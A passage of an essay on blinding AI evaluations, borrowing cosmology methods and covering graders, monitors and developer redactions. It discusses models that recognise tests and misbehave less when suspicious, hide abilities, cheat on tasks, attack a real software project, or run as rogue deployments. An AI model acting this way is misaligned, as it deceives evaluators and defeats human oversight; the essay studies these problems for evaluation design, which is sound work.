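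The analysts use these transcripts to repair the graders and choose which tasks to exclude. Every decision applies to all three models. Suppose the new model passes 46 per cent of the tasks, the older one 38 and the weakened one 30. A, B and C each label a random mixture of the three models' results, so all three come out at about 38 per cent. The older model's score is public, so with only two models anyone could work out from the average of 42 per cent that the new model had scored 46. Adding the weakened model, whose score is unknown, prevents this.

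This hides the new model's total and which attempts belong to it, but analysts can still see whether an attempt failed. They could therefore raise the new model's score from 46 to 50 per cent by dropping 24 tasks that all three models had failed. The older model's score would also rise, from 38 to 41 per cent, and readers could notice the change by comparing it with that model's published score. To prevent analysts from searching for such tasks, reviewers should judge each task before they learn whether any model passed it.

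### Altered score files for the statistics

Once the team has fixed its grading and exclusions, it can choose its statistics without the transcripts, so it can use a version of the KiDS and HSC blinds. The key-holder encrypts the true scores and gives the analysts three score files, one of them true. The key-holder makes each false file by changing some passes to failures or some failures to passes. Muir and colleagues list a similar technique, adding or removing events, among the blinding methods used in particle physics.

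With 300 tasks, changing 12 outcomes moves the score by 4 percentage points. As in HSC, the key-holder secretly decides whether the true file has the lowest, middle or highest score. If the true score is 46 per cent, the analysts might receive files with 38, 42 and 46 per cent, or 42, 46 and 50, or 46, 50 and 54. The key-holder should change only tasks of medium difficulty, because a file in which a strong model fails the easiest tasks would look altered.

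The analysts run their full analysis on all three files. They draft a conclusion for each and, as in the first KiDS scheme, send everything to the key-holder before the reveal. The blind hides whether the model is above or below the threshold only if the shifts are large enough to put files on both sides of it. If the files gave 30, 34 and 38 per cent, everyone would know that the model was below 50. The blind also fails if the analysts can open the transcripts, since checking two well-chosen tasks would identify the true file. Different people should therefore do the grading and the statistics.

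### A shift based on task difficulty

DES adds the difference between two theoretical predictions to its measured correlations. A team evaluating an AI can't do this with passes and failures. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, adding 0.1 gives 1.1 and 0.1, which reveal the shift because they are impossible scores. A shift can also push averages over several attempts below 0 or above 100 per cent. The team can instead change outcomes at random, with probabilities calculated from a model of task difficulty such as METR's.

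Let p be the predicted chance of success for a reference time horizon and p′ the chance for a hidden one. If p′ is larger, a program leaves the passes alone and turns each failure into a pass with probability

(p′ − p) / (1 − p).

If p′ is smaller, the program keeps every failure and changes each pass to a failure with probability (p − p′)/p. In both cases, a model whose true chance of success is p has a chance of p′ in the altered results. The table gives an example with β = 1, for which METR's formula becomes p = h/(h + t). The reference horizon is 4 hours and the hidden one is 8 hours.

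| Length of task | Chance at reference horizon | Chance at hidden horizon | Failures turned into passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% | 17% |

If the true horizon is 4 hours, the blinded scores imply 8 hours. If it is 5 hours, a perfect blind would double it to 10, but the blinded scores at the table's three task lengths would imply 9.8, 9.5 and 9.2 hours. These fall short because the reference horizon differs from the true one, and the DES method has the same kind of error. The shortfall is much smaller than METR's error bars.

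More seriously, the shift can conceal broken tasks. Anthropic advises teams to suspect that a task is faulty when a strong model fails it in every one of many attempts. If the model fails a broken 4-hour task eight times, this blind turns two or three of those failures into passes on average, which hides the warning sign. The team must therefore finish checking individual tasks before it applies the shift.

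For a time horizon, rescaling the human completion times is a better blind than altering the scores. METR's formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon h to the human completion time t, so if the key-holder multiplies all the completion times by a secret factor of 1.6, the fitted horizon also becomes 1.6 times as long. The passes and failures don't change, and the curve fits exactly as well. This resembles HSC's false calibration. Analysts would have to work without the true completion times, and anyone who remembered a few of them could undo the blind. An ordinary pass rate doesn't depend on completion times, so hiding one would still require altering the scores.

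### Criteria for lifting the first blind

The table lists possible unblinding criteria for the shuffled labels, again with 300 tasks. The thresholds are illustrative. Each row also includes what happens after a failure, which DES had not specified when its Year 6 data failed their tests.

| Test | Threshold | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| A known correct solution passes the grader | Every task | Repair the task, or drop it for all three models |
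| An agent that does nothing | Passes no task | Repair the grader and regrade every attempt |
| Readers check all attempts flagged as cheating and a random 10% of the rest | At least 95% of flags confirmed, and cheating in at most 1% of the rest | Revise the detector and check a new sample |
| Tasks excluded after the first run | At most 15, changing the average of the three models by at most 1 point | Use the full set of tasks for the main result |
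| Older model's score | Within 5 points of its published value | Check prompts and tools; if no cause is found in two weeks, publish with the failure stated |
| Attempts lost to technical faults | At most 2% for each model | Repeat the lost attempts for all three models |

The key-holder runs the last two tests, because they require knowing which model is which, and tells the analysts only whether each test passed. The limit on exclusions would catch a one-sided search. For example, if analysts dropped 15 tasks that all three models had failed, the average would rise from 38 to 40 per cent, which is twice the permitted change.

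Before the key-holder reveals the labels, the team also writes down how it will interpret the result. It might allow one attempt per task, count cheating as a failure and treat the threshold as crossed if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is above 50 per cent. A model that passed 138 of 300 tasks would score 46 per cent, but its interval would extend to about 52 per cent, so the team would have to treat the threshold as crossed and apply the extra safeguards.

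## What stands in the way of blind AI evaluations?

The blinds described above suit a team that has a fixed set of tasks, time to check them and control of its own data. Evaluators of the most capable AI models often lack at least one of these. Splitting up the work, appointing a monitor and reusing a frozen pipeline would solve most of the practical problems. Blinding helps much less when the developer controls the evidence, and it doesn't address behaviour in untested conditions or models that recognise a test.

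### Finding faults without learning the score

Evaluators find broken tasks and cheating by reading transcripts, but a transcript usually shows whether the attempt succeeded. If a model passes about half its tasks, reading 60 random transcripts reveals its pass rate to within about 6 percentage points. The KiDS team also complained that its blind slowed the search for faults, but its analysts could inspect a galaxy without learning anything about S8.

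One solution is to have one group read the transcripts and another choose the statistics, as the altered score files require. This blinds the statisticians better than the readers. The readers will know roughly what the score is, and if they also know the danger threshold, they can look harder for faults when the score falls on one side of it. They should therefore have to read as many passing transcripts as failing ones.

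Another solution is to debug on a separate sample. Suppose a team sets aside 100 of its 300 tasks for debugging and seals the results of the other 200. The random error on a score of 46 per cent rises modestly, from 2.9 to 3.5 points. If the readers find that 8 of the 100 open tasks are impossible, the team can estimate that about 8 per cent of the sealed ones are as well. A sealed score of 46 per cent then becomes 46/0.92, or 50 per cent, and the uncertainty in the share of broken tasks adds an error of only about 1.5 points. The team can choose this formula before it sees the score, and nobody has to decide which sealed tasks to drop.

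The method often misses rare faults. If a model can cheat on 1 per cent of tasks, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of those tasks will be among the 100 open ones. The team should therefore read the sealed transcripts after unblinding and publish any corrected score beside the frozen one.

Some investigations start without a score to hide. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and may revise its searches as it learns more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should mostly do this kind of open-ended research. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still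 too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

A frozen pipeline would hinder such a search, but it could help with the count that follows. Investigators could explore a tenth of the records, write down what they will count as misbehaviour, and then apply that definition to the rest. But if the records contain only ten cases in total, a tenth of them will contain one on average. The investigators would then have to search all the records, and should present their count as a minimum rather than a blind measurement.

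### Danger that cannot wait

An evaluation may turn up something people need to know at once, such as a model attacking a real computer system. A team that keeps its results sealed until a planned date could leave a dangerous model in use for weeks.

Clinical trials have the same problem, since a drug may harm patients while the researchers are still blind. The usual solution, described in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on clinical trial data monitoring committees, is for a committee of outside experts to review the results as they accumulate. The committee can recommend stopping or changing the trial, while the people who run it normally stay blind to the comparison between treatments.

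The committee needs rules because repeated looks at the data produce false alarms. If it tests five times for an effect at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a widely used remedy that requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. With five looks, the first requires a result of about 4.6σ and the last about 2.0σ.

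An AI evaluation could appoint a similar monitor, who sees the true results and can alert the developer or a regulator. But it should not copy the thresholds used in drug trials, because stopping a trial by mistake can deprive patients of a useful treatment, whereas a false alarm about a model may take only a few days to check. The first attack on a real system should trigger an alert.

For less clear-cut behaviour, the rule can set a threshold for how often it occurs. Suppose the team considers a rate of 1 per cent tolerable and tells the monitor to raise the alarm if the model misbehaves at least five times in the first 100 trials. The monitor will raise the alarm in about one in 300 evaluations if the true rate is 1 per cent, and in 98 per cent of evaluations if it is 10 per cent. Analysts who know the rule and hear no alarm do learn a little about the result, since they can be fairly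 sure that the rate is below 10 per cent. That seems acceptable, because the team can otherwise keep the analysis blind and still be warned of a problem.

### Four years and a few months

*Cosmological results from the full Dark Energy Survey* (Ferté 2026) reports that the DES Year 6 analysis took about four years. Each round of tests to choose which angular scales to keep took a million processor-hours, and any change to the analysis meant repeating the round. AI developers replace their models within months, so few people would still be using a model by the end of a four-year evaluation.

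The comparison overstates the burden of blinding, because most of the DES papers describe measurements, calibrations and models that an unblinded team would also have needed. AI evaluations can also be slow without blinding. METR's review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of its 15 July 2026 models appeared on 5 November, almost four months later.

A team can save time by freezing its pipeline once and reusing it for each new model. The tasks, grader, statistics and unblinding criteria are then ready on the day the model arrives, and nobody can adapt them to its results. But reused tasks become known, and developers may train on them, either deliberately or because copies have spread across the internet. A stronger model may also cheat in ways that the old grader does not detect.

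Replacing some of the tasks each time would help expose such training. Suppose a new model passes 65 per cent of 200 old tasks but only 45 per cent of 100 new ones. The new tasks might be harder, so the team also runs an older model that cannot have trained on either set. If that model passes 40 per cent of each set, the new tasks are probably not harder, and the new model has probably trained on the old ones. The random error on this comparison is about 8.5 points, so the team could detect a 20-point advantage but would miss one of 5 points.

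Reused evaluations also share a weakness with long-running surveys, which inherit choices made after someone saw an earlier result. If a team revises its grader because the last model's score looked wrong, the next evaluation is only partly blind. The team can show how much the revision changed scores by running at least one model through both versions of the pipeline and publishing both results.

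### When the developer holds the evidence

In a galaxy survey, the people who hold the blinding key want to know the answer but rarely stand to make money from it. An AI developer has a financial stake in the result, and often holds the data and can restrict what outsiders publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

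Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions. This is close to the opposite of blinding, because the evidence is hidden from readers rather than from the analysts.

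The estimate also depended on the kind of analysis choices that blinding protects from bias. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

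A difference of 0.03 is not meaningful when reasonable analyses differ by more than 1, but it allowed Anthropic to describe the speed-up as less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

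METR could have limited its own freedom in the analysis by choosing the benchmarks and method before it calculated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the team did not simply find what it expected. But blinding METR could not have hidden the numbers from Anthropic, which had produced most of them.

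### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and one measure under discussion was having their employees watch the evaluators work.

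The terms differ between assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement with Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions.

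| Assessment | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, early 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave without any announcement; no veto over the report | Disclose redactions that it considered highly relevant |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it; Anthropic redacted nothing | State that nothing had been redacted |
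| Speed-up at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose the redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

The newer terms give evaluators more control over their conclusions, but developers still have considerable influence over which evidence the public sees. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees tell it.

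Redactions on the scale of November's are not typical. METR counted five redactions in the public version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, and found the company's label "intellectual property protection" appropriate for four of them. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of the redactions for the earlier GPT-5 evaluation had affected the conclusions.

Evaluators can also hold back criticism even when nothing is redacted. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models and depends on their cooperation. In the four-company report, METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still publishes criticism. In May 2026, it wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

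A third party that works for neither the developer nor the evaluator could hold the key, which would be part of the remedy. The developer could also decide on redactions while it is still blind. The evaluator would send a draft with the results left blank, or with several possible results as in the KiDS drafts, and the developer would mark the passages that reveal trade secrets. The developer then could not redact a finding for being unfavourable. At present, outsiders have no good way to check OpenAI's promise not to do this. Blind redaction would work for tests the evaluator runs itself, but not for internal data the developer already knows.

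When the evidence must stay secret, a second qualified group should read all of it and state publicly whether it agrees. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should see METR's full report. Cotra prefers to publish as much evidence as possible, partly because this lets other scientists judge the evaluators. Publication is the better protection where feasible, because a second group's confidential review only gives the public another opinion to trust.

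### A subject that notices the test

An AI model may behave differently if it suspects a test, whereas measuring a galaxy does not change its shape. Models now voice this suspicion more often. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's own account of how it tested the model, reports more signs of such awareness than its predecessor showed. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test.

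The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are safer or that they are better at spotting tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of trials when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1 per cent when it does. If it is suspicious in 20 per cent of trials, the evaluators will measure a rate of 6.6 per cent. If its successor has the same tendencies but is suspicious in 70 per cent of trials, they will measure 3.1 per cent. The measured rate has more than halved, although the successor would behave just as badly in real use.

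Hiding the results from the analysts does not fix this. If a key-holder gave them three score files, all three would contain the same distortion, and a frozen pipeline would reproduce it. Counting only the trials in which the model mentions no test does not reliably correct for it either, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Cotra raises a related worry, that training may have taught models to do well on the benchmarks developers use to measure their alignment.

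Evaluators would also need to blind the model, as double-blind medical trials blind patients. They could build tests from records of real use and check whether the model can distinguish these tests from real records. If it sorted 100 of each by guessing, it should get about 50 per cent right, give or take 3.5 points. A score of 80 per cent would show that the model could recognise the tests. A score near 50 would be less conclusive, because the model might hide its ability or notice other clues during a longer task.

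Evaluators can also study what models do outside tests. Apollo, for example, will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they may contain few situations in which misbehaviour would have benefited the model, and the model may still suspect that someone is monitoring it.

### From the tests to everything else

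Even if the model noticed nothing, a blind would protect only what the team infers from the data it has. If a model completes 300 randomly chosen trials without misbehaving, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 1 per cent, but only for the kinds of situation the team sampled. Suppose that one use in 1,000 is of a kind the tests never covered, and the model misbehaves in half of those. That would be 500 cases in a million uses, and analysing the 300 trials more carefully would not reveal them.

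Cosmologists also extrapolate, but they can use ΛCDM to do so, and a lensing survey can contradict that theory's prediction for S8. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of how behaviour carries over from one situation to another, or from one model to the next.

Evaluators can still test whether their extrapolations work. Before a new model arrives, a team could write down how it expects the model to behave under untested conditions, such as longer tasks, new tools or less supervision. It would then give the sealed predictions to an outsider and have other people run the tests. Each prediction needs a range and a probability, because a vague prediction cannot be proved wrong. In its Frontier Risk Report, for example, METR expected "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, to become substantially harder to stop within months. METR gave a reason and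 planned another assessment for late 2026, but the report's executive summary contains no number to check against the new results.

Suppose a team makes ten independent predictions and gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing the result. About nine of the ranges should contain it. If only five do, the team was almost certainly overconfident, because five or fewer would succeed only about once in 600 cases if the 90 per cent figure were accurate. The team should also compare its predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the last one. If its predictions are no more accurate than the rule's, the evaluation has added little.

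Developers already have some of what this requires. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics, among other material, according to a list that Mowshowitz quotes. The company could file sealed forecasts of this kind with METR before each training run and let METR publish how accurate they were, even if the company kept the underlying data secret.

A good record would justify more trust in the next prediction of the same kind, but it would be a much weaker reason to trust a prediction about a sudden jump in capability, or about a model that behaves well until it has a rare chance to do serious harm. Ordinary conditions do not give the model that chance, and developers cannot safely create a real one. They would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model reaches its decisions, and safeguards that hold even if the prediction is wrong.
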